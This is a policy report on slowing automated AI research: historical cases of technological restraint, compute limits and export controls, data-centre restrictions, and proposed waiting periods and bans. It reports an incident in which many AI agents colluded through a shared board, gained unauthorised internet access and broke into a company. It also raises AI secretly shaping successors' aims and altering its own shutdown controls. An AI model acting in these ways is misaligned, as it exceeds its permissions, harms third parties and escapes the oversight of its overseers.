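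The technologies that societies hold back can be very valuable. AI Impacts estimates that reflecting sunlight to cool the planet could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most experiments. During the covid pandemic, companies did not deliberately infect volunteers to test the first vaccines, although doing so might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner. One reason is that regulators and ethics boards are blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

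But it is often unclear whether anyone who could have acted was tempted to. Nuclear power gives a country cleaner air, but the company that builds the reactor cannot charge for the lives this saves. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much of the value they create, and they can sell each new model while they develop the next.

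The cases also don't show how often restraint succeeds, because the people who collected them were looking for examples of it. The stated aim of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is to find situations in which someone gave up a valuable technology because of harm to others. When AI Impacts published *Incentivized technologies not pursued* as a running list, the project had studied only three cases in detail and had not yet investigated others, including CFCs, human genetic engineering and biological weapons. Grace calls the economic value of the technologies on her own list a guess. There is also a bias in the other direction, because inventions that people abandoned early leave fewer traces than those they built. To estimate a success rate, someone would have to list technologies that people expected to be valuable at a given date and count how many they held back.

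Failed attempts to hold back a technology matter most where the gains from it were largest. England tried to stop other countries from acquiring its industrial technology by banning exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. In 1789 Samuel Slater left for America having memorized the design of English spinning machines, and by the end of 1790 he had a mill running in Rhode Island. Parliament lifted the last of the bans in 1843. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites this failure and concludes that regulation may delay AI's economic effects but is "unlikely" to block explosive growth.

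England, however, was using the machines at home as fast as it could. Its failure shows that keeping a technology from rivals is hard, which is a different task from agreeing with them to hold back. The 2023 review also uses a demanding test, which is whether regulation could keep economic growth at its historical rate for several decades. A rule could fail that test and still slow a takeoff enough to matter.

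Attempts at international agreement have failed too. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would control atomic energy, but the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws on an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The review also describes the episode as somewhat encouraging, because a new technology briefly led leaders to consider ideas they would normally have dismissed.

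### How AI compares

The successful efforts tended to involve activity that outsiders could see, few producers, an acceptable substitute and a technology of modest military value. No case has all four features to the same degree, and five cases are too few to say which feature matters most.

| Technology | Can outsiders see it? | Who could make it? | Substitute | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
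| Cloned or edited babies | Usually only after a birth | Few skilled teams | Ordinary fertility treatment, embryo tests | Little for decades |
| Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Mostly, through published research | A small scientific community | Waiting, or safer experiments | Little at the time |
| Nuclear power | Yes, during years of construction | Few reactor builders | Coal, gas and later renewables | Modest for electricity alone |
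| CFCs | Yes, in the atmosphere | A handful of large companies | Replacement chemicals | Little |
| Biological weapons | No, ordinary laboratories can hide them | Many governments | Other weapons | Modest for nuclear powers |
| Automated AI research | Data centres yes, the work inside them no | Few leading companies | Slower research led by people | Potentially very large |

AI development is hard to see. Neighbours and inspectors can tell early that someone is building a nuclear power station, but a data centre training an AI model may look the same as one updating a search engine, as AI Impacts points out. Even METR's team inside Anthropic could only guess how much AI had contributed to the company's acceleration.

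Automating AI research has a substitute, but a worse one than CFCs had. Companies could keep people in charge of the research and still sell useful products, but they would give up the speed that makes automation attractive. A company that accepted this limit would fall behind one that didn't. Refrigerator makers faced no such disadvantage once their competitors also had to use the chemicals that replaced CFCs.

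If Dafoe's account of competition is right, military value is probably the greatest obstacle to restraint, but it does not make restraint impossible. More than thirty countries have started or considered nuclear weapons programmes. Most gave up, in some cases because an ally promised protection, but several built the bomb. If AI research sped up tenfold in just one country, the others would have strong reasons to abandon their own limits.

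AI may also leave less room for partial success. A country that builds half as many nuclear power stations produces about half as much nuclear waste, but if a single AI developer could start a takeoff, stopping nine out of ten might achieve little. Scientific taboos can be powerful, but they can also collapse quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. Researchers had barely begun work in that field when the taboo formed, whereas many thousands of people have already built careers in AI.

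The small number of leading AI developers favours restraint more than any other feature of the technology. Only a few companies own enough chips to compete at the frontier, so they are easier to identify and regulate than the many laboratories that could grow microbes. But this advantage shrinks as software improves. If training efficiency keeps rising about threefold a year, a model that takes 9,000 chips to train today would take about 1,000 in two years, and more companies and governments could afford to build it.

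## Would limits on computing power slow a takeoff, or only postpone a faster one?

A limit on computing power would probably slow a fully automated research loop while the limit lasted, but the loop might still accelerate. Whether a faster takeoff followed would depend largely on chip production in the meantime. If factories kept making AI chips that companies could not yet use, the companies could switch them all on when the limit ended.

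### Why compute is easier to control than software

Anyone with a copy of an algorithm can easily share it, but a chip can only be in one place, and while one company uses its full capacity nobody else can. This difference is central to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), the first full statement of the case for governing AI through its hardware. They mention that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

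Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the buildings that house them can cover several football fields. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, but nobody has a good way to measure a research team's talent.

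Few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. NVIDIA had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A rule for a handful of companies could therefore cover most of the world's supply.

However, to find out whether a data centre is running automated AI research, a regulator would need the owner to monitor its customers, which raises privacy problems. Some specialised systems could also be dangerous while using too little compute to be noticed.

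### What halving compute would do

In the growth equation, the growth rate of software quality is proportional to *C*^λ, where *C* is compute. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40, so halving compute multiplies the growth rate by 0.5^1.40, or about 0.38. The first doubling of software quality would then take about 12 months instead of 4.5.

Halving compute leaves *r* unchanged, so the loop would still accelerate, but progress would take about 48 months instead of 17 to reach ten times today's pace. If λ is really 1, halving compute would only halve the initial speed.

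Freezing compute would achieve less than cutting it. The 17-month calculation already holds compute fixed. If a company's compute doubled every year instead, the same equation would give about 10 months, so a freeze would add roughly seven months.

A freeze could have a larger effect if past growth in compute has inflated the estimates of *r*. If the true value with fixed compute were more than about 28% below the 1.39 used in the 17-month calculation, a freeze could make the loop fade instead of accelerate.

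### If experiments are a hard bottleneck

These calculations leave out the compute that companies need for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, doubling both research labour and compute for experiments doubles research effort, so halving both cuts it in half, however well extra researchers can make up for missing experiments. After that, if researchers can replace experiments, better software gradually makes up for the lost chips. If they can't, the remaining chips cap research effort, and halving them halves the cap for as long as the limit lasts.

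Limits on compute would then be powerful, but less necessary, because a loop with such a ceiling would probably not run away anyway.

The result changes again if researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. Whitfill and Wu measure how many such experiments a company can run by dividing its research compute by its training compute. Suppose a company uses 300 units for training and 100 for research. If both are halved, to 150 and 50, the company can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, each half the size. Its next model would be smaller, but its software research might hardly slow down.

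A cap on training alone could even speed up that research. If the company had to halve its training compute but kept all 100 units for research, it could run twice as many near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu did not study caps, and their data on this version of the model are weak. But if that version is right, a government that wants to slow the loop should limit the compute used for research as well as the size of the final training run.

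The evidence grade for the effect of compute limits on the loop is "modelled".

### Chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. NVIDIA responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, and the government restricted the H800 too in October 2023.

Controls on advanced chips seem to have made compute scarce for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, without preventing it from building a strong model. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 performed nearly as well as leading American models, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

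Smuggling also weakened the export controls. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade.

Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 finding that open models lag the best closed ones by about four months. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models, so this suggests that the controls have not kept them far behind. It doesn't measure the effect of the controls, however, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. With unlimited chips, Chinese developers might have caught up completely or stayed behind for other reasons.

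Even if export controls hold back Chinese developers, they may not slow a takeoff. Chip supply is hard to increase quickly, so a chip that NVIDIA can't sell in China may go to an American company instead. The controls could then speed up the leading developers. A larger lead might let those developers take more time over safety, but only if they chose to.

Congress may tighten export controls on chips before the end of the year, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). WPXI reports that lawmakers have held two hearings over concerns that more powerful NVIDIA chips could have reached China. There is evidence from AI that export controls can make chips scarcer for a rival, but the claim that they slow a takeoff has only been argued, not observed.

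### Caps on training runs

Governments already use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Developers who pass these thresholds have extra duties, but they may still train the model.

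A cap would forbid training runs above a set size. *Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, gives an example limit of 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model. A 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs could reach the training limit in about 17 days if every chip ran at its peak speed for 8-bit operations, though real training runs are slower.

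Better algorithms gradually weaken any fixed cap on computing power. If software advances double training efficiency every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take only about 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years. A developer could then stay within the cap and train a model that today would need 40 times the permitted compute.

To keep the same models out of reach, regulators would have to lower the cap as fast as algorithms become more efficient. It would fall from 10²⁷ to 10²⁵ in about two and a half years, or a little over four if efficiency only triples each year. Aguirre's plan would let an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve, but each reduction would bring more companies under the rule and probably provoke more opposition.

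The erosion could be slower than these figures suggest, because a cap would keep developers from reaching the scale at which some algorithms help most. But developers could put more effort into methods that improve a model after training, or into software that lets several small models work together.

A regulator also has to decide what counts as training. A company could train a large model and use its answers to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Aguirre's rules close this loophole by counting the large model's compute toward the small model's total. They also count fine-tuning and data preparation, but leave out trial models that people decide to discard. Much of a company's experimental research could therefore continue outside the training cap.

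Reporting thresholds have been observed in AI, but the case for a cap that keeps companies below a given level of capability is based only on models that project how quickly algorithms will improve.

### Licences for large clusters

A licence could cover the machines instead of individual models. Under Aguirre's plan, a cluster of closely connected chips able to perform 10¹⁸ operations per second would need a remote "governor", a system that receives data about the cluster's activity, to regularly approve further computation. At NVIDIA's stated peak 8-bit speed for Rubin, fewer than 60 GPUs would reach that threshold, so the rule would cover many organisations besides the leading AI companies.

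Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale compute from such controls, partly to protect privacy. They also discuss chips that can connect to only a limited number of other chips, and systems that require several parties to approve a risky training run before it starts. Some of these ideas still need basic research.

A licence could target the feedback loop more directly than a training cap would. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres. A regulator could then stop automated experiments without shutting down a hospital's computing there, if it could tell the two workloads apart.

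Governments already control some dangerous technologies through their inputs. Countries restrict access to nuclear material, and the Chemical Weapons Convention covers some of the chemicals used to make weapons. Licensing inputs is therefore graded "observed in other technologies", but the claim that licences would slow automated AI research is graded "argued only".

### Limits on building data centres

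In 2026, Americans began restricting data centres in large numbers, mostly because of electricity prices, water and noise rather than fear of a takeoff. These restrictions are the closest the United States has come to a real-world test of limiting compute growth.

On 3 August the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid and halted new approvals until the audit was complete. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that companies had asked for 474 gigawatts of new connections, about 90% of it for data centres, on a grid whose record demand was 91 gigawatts. In September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for these projects too.

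The pause on environmental permits lasted about eight weeks. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*, dates its end to 16 November and reports that the first new permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* describes the grid audit as complete. But La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the grid operator had finished only gathering information on community impacts and planned to present its full findings on 10 December. Neither outlet reports that approvals for grid connections have resumed. Abbott has since lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised her own moratorium.

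Developers could avoid some of these restrictions. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) says the August order might not apply to data centres that generated all their own power or were in one of about 50 counties outside the main grid. Construction continued at sites that already had approval, including the Stargate campus in Abilene, which Oracle is building for OpenAI. Oracle said in September that six of its eight buildings were ready, which Epoch AI converts to 618 megawatts. Much of the 474 gigawatts might never have been built anyway. Kern quotes the state's chief utility regulator as saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

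Voters also restricted data centres directly. On 3 November, communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures, and 40 of the results favoured new limits or requirements, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* puts the number of measures at 45, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* puts it at 47.

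At least six of the measures were outright bans, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). One Kansas measure sets a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Others only require public hearings, pause approvals for 180 days or limit each site to 25 megawatts.

A 25-megawatt limit still allows a lot of AI research. By NVIDIA's figures, such a site could hold about 10,000 Rubin GPUs, which at peak speed could reach Aguirre's training limit of 10²⁷ operations in a little over two months. Companies can also build elsewhere.

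Ohio's ballot measures on data centres will affect future projects more than existing ones. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) predicts that projects with permits or already under construction will go ahead largely as planned. Because new capacity will be harder to add, existing data centres may become more valuable, which would benefit the companies that own them.

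Both episodes show that governments and voters can delay or block individual projects, an effect we therefore label "observed in AI". Nobody has measured an effect on AI progress, so the claim that limits on construction would slow a takeoff is still "argued only". A data centre refused a permit in 2026 would probably have taken a year or more to open, so any effect on compute would come later. A statewide rule could have a larger effect, and campaigners in Ohio hope to hold a 2027 vote on a constitutional amendment that would set a 25-megawatt limit.

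### The overhang objection

Critics of pauses argue that a limit on compute could make the eventual takeoff faster. While the limit is in force, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms, which creates a stock of unused chips and ideas called an overhang. When the limit ends, developers apply all of it at once, and AI makes years' worth of progress in weeks. Society also misses the intermediate models, whose smaller failures could have shown regulators and safety researchers what to fix. If some developers ignore the limit, they can catch up with those who obey it, so more companies may be racing when it ends.

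Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a related argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay from February 2023. He thought that reaching powerful AI sooner would probably make the takeoff slower, because there would be less of a compute overhang. A slower takeoff would give people more time to learn from experience how to make AI safe and to adapt to it.

The growth equation supports part of Altman's case. If companies have a quarter as many chips when AI takes over the research, the loop starts more slowly. But his argument works only if starting early does not also speed up chip production. Powerful AI attracts money, much of which companies spend on chips. In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was trying to raise trillions of dollars to expand chip production. Data centres such as the one in Abilene add to the compute that would be available in a takeoff,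 so building them quickly reduces the advantage he saw in starting early.

### A two-year cap

Suppose that companies could train AI today that would take over all AI research, but a cap on computing power stops them for two years. Regulators lower the cap as algorithms improve, so that companies can't train such systems with less compute. Chip production either continues, giving companies four times as much compute by the end of the two years, or stops and restarts too slowly to affect the takeoff. Human researchers either improve software ninefold in that time or make no progress. Today's pace would give a fortyfold improvement, but the ninefold figure assumes that the cap also makes experiments harder.

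The table uses the same λ and β as the 17-month calculation. "Pace" means how fast software quality grows compared with today.

| Policy | Pace when AI takes over the research | Further time until the pace is ten times today's | Total time from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, compute doubles every year | 1 | 10 months | 10 months |
| Cap, chips and ideas accumulate | 16 | None | 24 months |
| Cap, only chips accumulate | 7 | Under 1 month | 25 months |
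| Cap, only ideas accumulate | 2.4 | 6 months | 30 months |
| Cap, neither accumulates | 1 | 17 months | 41 months |

The overhang objection is right if chips accumulate. A speed-up that would have taken ten months then takes less than one, and if ideas accumulate too, progress exceeds ten times today's pace on the first day. The effect is smaller with λ at 1 and *r* unchanged, but stored chips alone would still shorten the speed-up from about 13 months to about 4.

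But in every case with a cap, progress reaches ten times today's pace at least 14 months later than it would without one. A cap would give people more time to prepare for the takeoff but might leave them much less time to respond once it began.

Chips accumulate only if someone pays for them. A company that could not use new chips for two years would have good reason to cancel orders, especially since newer chips would soon make the stored ones less valuable. Stored chips also need buildings and electricity before anyone can use them, so limits on data-centre construction could reduce the overhang from a cap by leaving companies without enough room to switch on all the chips at once. The result in the table is an extreme case because it assumes that companies could start using all the stored chips immediately.

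Sastry and colleagues discuss a yearly government quota for AI chip production, which would keep a stockpile from forming. But a quota would raise prices and discourage investment in factories. After it ended, production might take several years to increase. This delay would be a serious drawback for anyone who wanted more compute quickly, but it would also make a sudden jump in compute less likely.

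Alternatively, governments could buy most new AI chips at market prices and release them gradually from a "compute reserve". In one version, officials would review the evidence every six months and might let buyers have only half of what they had ordered, keeping the rest until the next review. Factories would still have customers, and the reserve could recover some of its costs by renting out chips for safer work. However, it would be expensive and would give officials great power over an entire industry. Managing supply this way has precedents in oil reserves and central banks, so its grade is "observed in other technologies". No government has tried a quota or a reserve to slow AI progress, and the claim that they would prevent a sudden jump is "modelled".

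Under the assumptions in the table, a reserve that held all the extra chips and then let companies' compute double each year would stretch the speed-up from under a month to about 10 months. Stored ideas, which the reserve could not limit, would shorten that to about 4 months.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what people could do with the extra time. Safety researchers might learn little without access to more advanced systems, which is the strongest part of Altman's argument. But they already have serious failures to study. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests set up a shared message board. They gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a cap, researchers could work on preventing failures like this without training anything more powerful. The extra time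 would help less if the dangerous failures of later systems were of a different kind.

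## Could national law set a speed limit on automated AI research, or ban it?

National law could slow automated AI research by controlling when a company may use a new model to develop the next one. No law in force does this. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the US Congress to pass such a law. Some members of Congress want to go further and ban self-improving AI, at least until a federal agency approves it.

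### Amodei's outline

Amodei had argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at any time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes much of the wording, and Common Dreams (2026) summarises all five:

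1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with roughly the access that employees have.
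4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait much longer.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before they could advance their models further.

The first two principles cover internal deployment, which is a company's own use of its models. This matters because a takeoff could begin inside a company, before customers or the public had seen the model.

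Some of these ideas have already been tried. METR's researchers have worked inside Anthropic, so embedded evaluators have the grade "observed in AI". However, thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The power to block a product has the grade "observed in other technologies", since medicines regulators refuse to approve drugs they consider unsafe. We can't tell from either example how much these powers would slow a takeoff.

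Amodei opposes a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian countries would build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and people harmed by AI to remain free to sue a company even if it followed the rules.

### How a waiting period works

The waiting period begins on the day a company finishes training a new model. Until it ends, the company can test the model and study its behavior, but its researchers have to keep using older models to develop the next one. The delay lengthens the time between model generations and gives people a chance to find a dangerous flaw before it can spread to a successor.

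Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the period.

To illustrate how much a wait could slow progress, suppose that each generation doubles software quality and that all progress stops during the wait. If a generation takes 90 days, just over four fit into a year, and software improves about 17-fold. A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, stretches each generation to 165 days and cuts the year's improvement to under 5-fold. If a generation takes only 10 days, the same wait cuts the number of doublings a year from 36 to about 4.

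| Hold after each model | Growth in a year if a generation takes 90 days | Growth in a year if a generation takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17-fold | About 100 billion-fold |
| 14 days | 11-fold | About 38,000-fold |
| 75 days | 4.6-fold | 20-fold |
| 270 days | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |

Software would probably hit other limits long before it improved 100 billion-fold, but the table shows that a fixed wait has a larger effect when the loop is faster. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses this to try to win over sceptics, arguing that anyone who doubts that AI will soon speed up its own development should expect the rule to have little effect.

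The calculation exaggerates the effect, because research doesn't stop during the wait. Suppose the older model gets half as much done each day as the new one would. In the 90-day case, it would finish 37.5 days' worth of work during a 75-day hold. Each round would then take about 128 days instead of 165, and software would improve about 7-fold in a year. If generations were as short as 10 days, the older model could finish another successor before the hold on the current one ended.

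Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect with a more detailed model. He assumed that a 60- to 90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. In his model, the rule delayed AI able to take over all AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from very wide ranges.

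Together, the two delays suggest that the wait would postpone the start of the takeoff and lengthen it by roughly 1.5 to 3 months, which could be a large share of a six-month takeoff. A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The evidence grade for waiting periods is "modelled" because Anthropic's experiment has only just begun.

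### Ways around the wait

By Ord's theorem, a minimum length for every round rules out a singularity but does not limit how much each round can add. In the table, a 75-day hold with 10-day generations allows software quality to grow 20-fold in a year. If each generation quadrupled quality instead of doubling it, the same hold would allow nearly 400-fold growth.

A rule that imposes the same wait for a small improvement as for a large one might encourage companies to save up improvements and train fewer, more powerful models. Regulators and safety researchers would then have fewer intermediate systems in which to spot early signs of trouble.

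A company could also avoid Amodei's wait by improving its models in small steps. It applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities". If gains of 5% were exempt, a company could make fifteen of them and double its software quality without waiting. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, but they would need a reliable measure of capability.

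Some improvements don't require a new model. A company can give an existing model better tools, let it work longer on each problem or run more copies of it. Engineers can also make the model cheaper to run, so the same budget pays for more automated researchers. If such improvements alone could keep the loop accelerating, the waiting period would not enforce a minimum generation time, and Ord's theorem would no longer rule out a singularity.

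The law would also have to define when a model is new. Developers often continue training a finished model or use its answers to train a smaller one. A model can also be useful before its training ends, so a waiting period that began only when training ended could miss weeks of research by unfinished versions. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) suggests a rule that avoids some of these disputes. In one version, a company could use any model for research if it was no more capable than the models the company had trained a set number of months earlier.

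Anthropic exempts safety research because companies need their best models to test safety methods and monitor other AI systems. But research into how models reason, or how to make them follow instructions, can also make them more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

Embedded evaluators could check those decisions if a law gave them access to records of what each model was doing. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research in such records, but it would rather drop the exemption if it proved too easy to abuse. Alternatively, a company could keep the exemption but publish the code and results of its safety research. Any advance in capability would then help its competitors too, so the company would gain less by disguising other work as safety research.

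### Longer waits and limits on research

The AI Futures Project's best guess for a longer wait is nine months. AI research could then use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. In the illustrative calculation, this wait limits a year's growth to between 2-fold and 2.5-fold, even if a generation takes only 10 days.

If the company released each model during a nine-month wait, the public could also use it before it took part in research. People outside the company could study its abilities and prepare for its successors. The wait would also delay when AI could sabotage research or secretly train the next model to share its own aims. But outsiders might use the released model for AI research and sell the results back to the company. Extending the wait to outside AI research would close this gap, although regulators would have many more users to check.

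Another approach limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would first require companies to report how they use their compute and have an independent auditor verify the figures. Their example company uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. The law would then require the company to move most of that 64% to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, so this policy is also graded "modelled".

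A cap on research compute would slow a company immediately, while a waiting period would have more effect later, when AI does more of the research. elifland and romeo consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A company might accept a cap more readily than a general limit on chips, because it could still earn money from the rest of its compute.

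IFP, an American think tank, proposes a rule that would take effect only if automated research became dangerous. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of research posed severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work, such as developing new uses for existing AI. This avoids slowing useful research too early, but if AI rapidly sped up its own development, a company could pass the threshold before anyone had measured it. The case for the design rests on argument alone.

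### What laws in force already cover

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in letting a government act against a particular model. Companies must test the most powerful general-purpose models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But these powers mainly cover models that a company puts on the European market, and the Act largely exempts earlier research and testing, so a company might use a model to automate its research for months before most of the Act's duties applied.

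In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mostly require reports, plans or audits. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. California's law requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from their internal use of models. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. The law gives the state no power to make a company wait before it uses a model for research. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company spending billions of dollars on chips.

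Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper concluded in a 2026 paper that AI regulations cover internal deployment poorly. California's reports are a partial exception, but a summary sent every few months could arrive after several rounds of a fast research loop. A report on one model also gives little information about a system the company keeps changing.

Companies can also satisfy a reporting law without telling regulators much. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a document to comply with SB 53 that is separate from the safety policy it uses itself. He fears that a company could game any required risk report. He supports independent audits of the reports but asks who would decide whether a report was good enough.

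Reporting duties are "observed in AI", but the claim that they slow a takeoff is "argued only". Reporting would still help a government enforce a speed limit. To check a 75-day wait, regulators would need to know when a company finished training each model, when that model began doing research and which tasks it performed. Current reporting laws do not require companies to report all of this.

### Two proposals for a ban

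In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

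Under those rules, a company would submit its plans to the department before developing a model and get the department's approval before releasing it to the public. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar said the pause would not apply to all AI systems.

The definition of superintelligence is hard to apply because a regulator would have to judge what a system could do before anyone had built it. To address this, the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions.

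Regulators could test for earlier warning signs, but the list may cover too much. Some existing chatbots can deceive people, and an AI agent that edits its own instructions arguably modifies its functions. If courts read the words broadly, the ban could cover products already on sale, but under a narrow reading a company could automate most of its research with systems that had none of the listed traits. A numerical threshold on a set of tests would be clearer, though developers might train models to score just below it.

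Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act deals more directly with the feedback loop. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a summary that Khanna gave CNBC in September. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency had approved the activity.

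The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside each company would report to it. Employees would face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, shutdown switches or activity logs, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Khanna says he based the bill on talks with safety organisations, including METR, rather than on requests from AI executives.

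The rules could be harder to ignore if they carried personal criminal liability rather than a fine that a large company can easily afford. But a court would still have to decide when a model is improving itself. AI might write most of the code for its successor while people choose the goals, or it might also choose the experiments while people approve the results once a week. Legislators would need to specify in the bill which of these arrangements requires a licence.

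Governments have banned or licensed other dangerous activities, from human cloning to nuclear power, so these tools are rated "observed in other technologies". The claim that either bill would prevent a fast takeoff is rated "argued only". A national ban would not bind developers abroad, and nobody has modelled how these bills would affect the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

### Ball's case against a ban

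Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, argues in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the debate confuses two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, people use a technology to make more or better versions of it, as railways carried the materials for building more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor by itself.

Ball supports laws to prevent companies from handing control of AI development to AI. But he sees almost no evidence that this is happening. METR measured faster progress on "well-specified tasks", and he suspects that people at Anthropic usually specify them. He adds that although METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, much of the research runs on inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models. Every leading company has greatly increased its supply of inference compute.

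If weak recursion were banned, researchers could lose tools that might lead to new medicines and materials, or that find security flaws before an enemy does. Companies also use AI to monitor other AI systems and to study how to make them safe, so Ball thinks a ban could make safety work much harder.

Ball's distinction is useful for deciding who controls the research, but it does not determine how fast the research will go. In the growth equation, progress can accelerate even while people do part of the work, if AI does a large enough share. Even if people set every goal, each generation of AI could still arrive sooner than the last. Ball expects that weak recursion could bring faster gains over the next year than any so far.

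His objection applies much more to a broad ban than to a waiting period. During a 75-day wait, a company could still use older models to write code, run experiments and look for new drugs. Amodei also treats self-improvement as a spectrum, from routine coding help to AI that builds its successors without human involvement. The wait is his attempt to separate the two without classifying every use of AI.

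### Who would benefit from the rules?

Critics also fear that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out smaller rivals. A start-up can indeed afford licences and audits less easily than Anthropic can.

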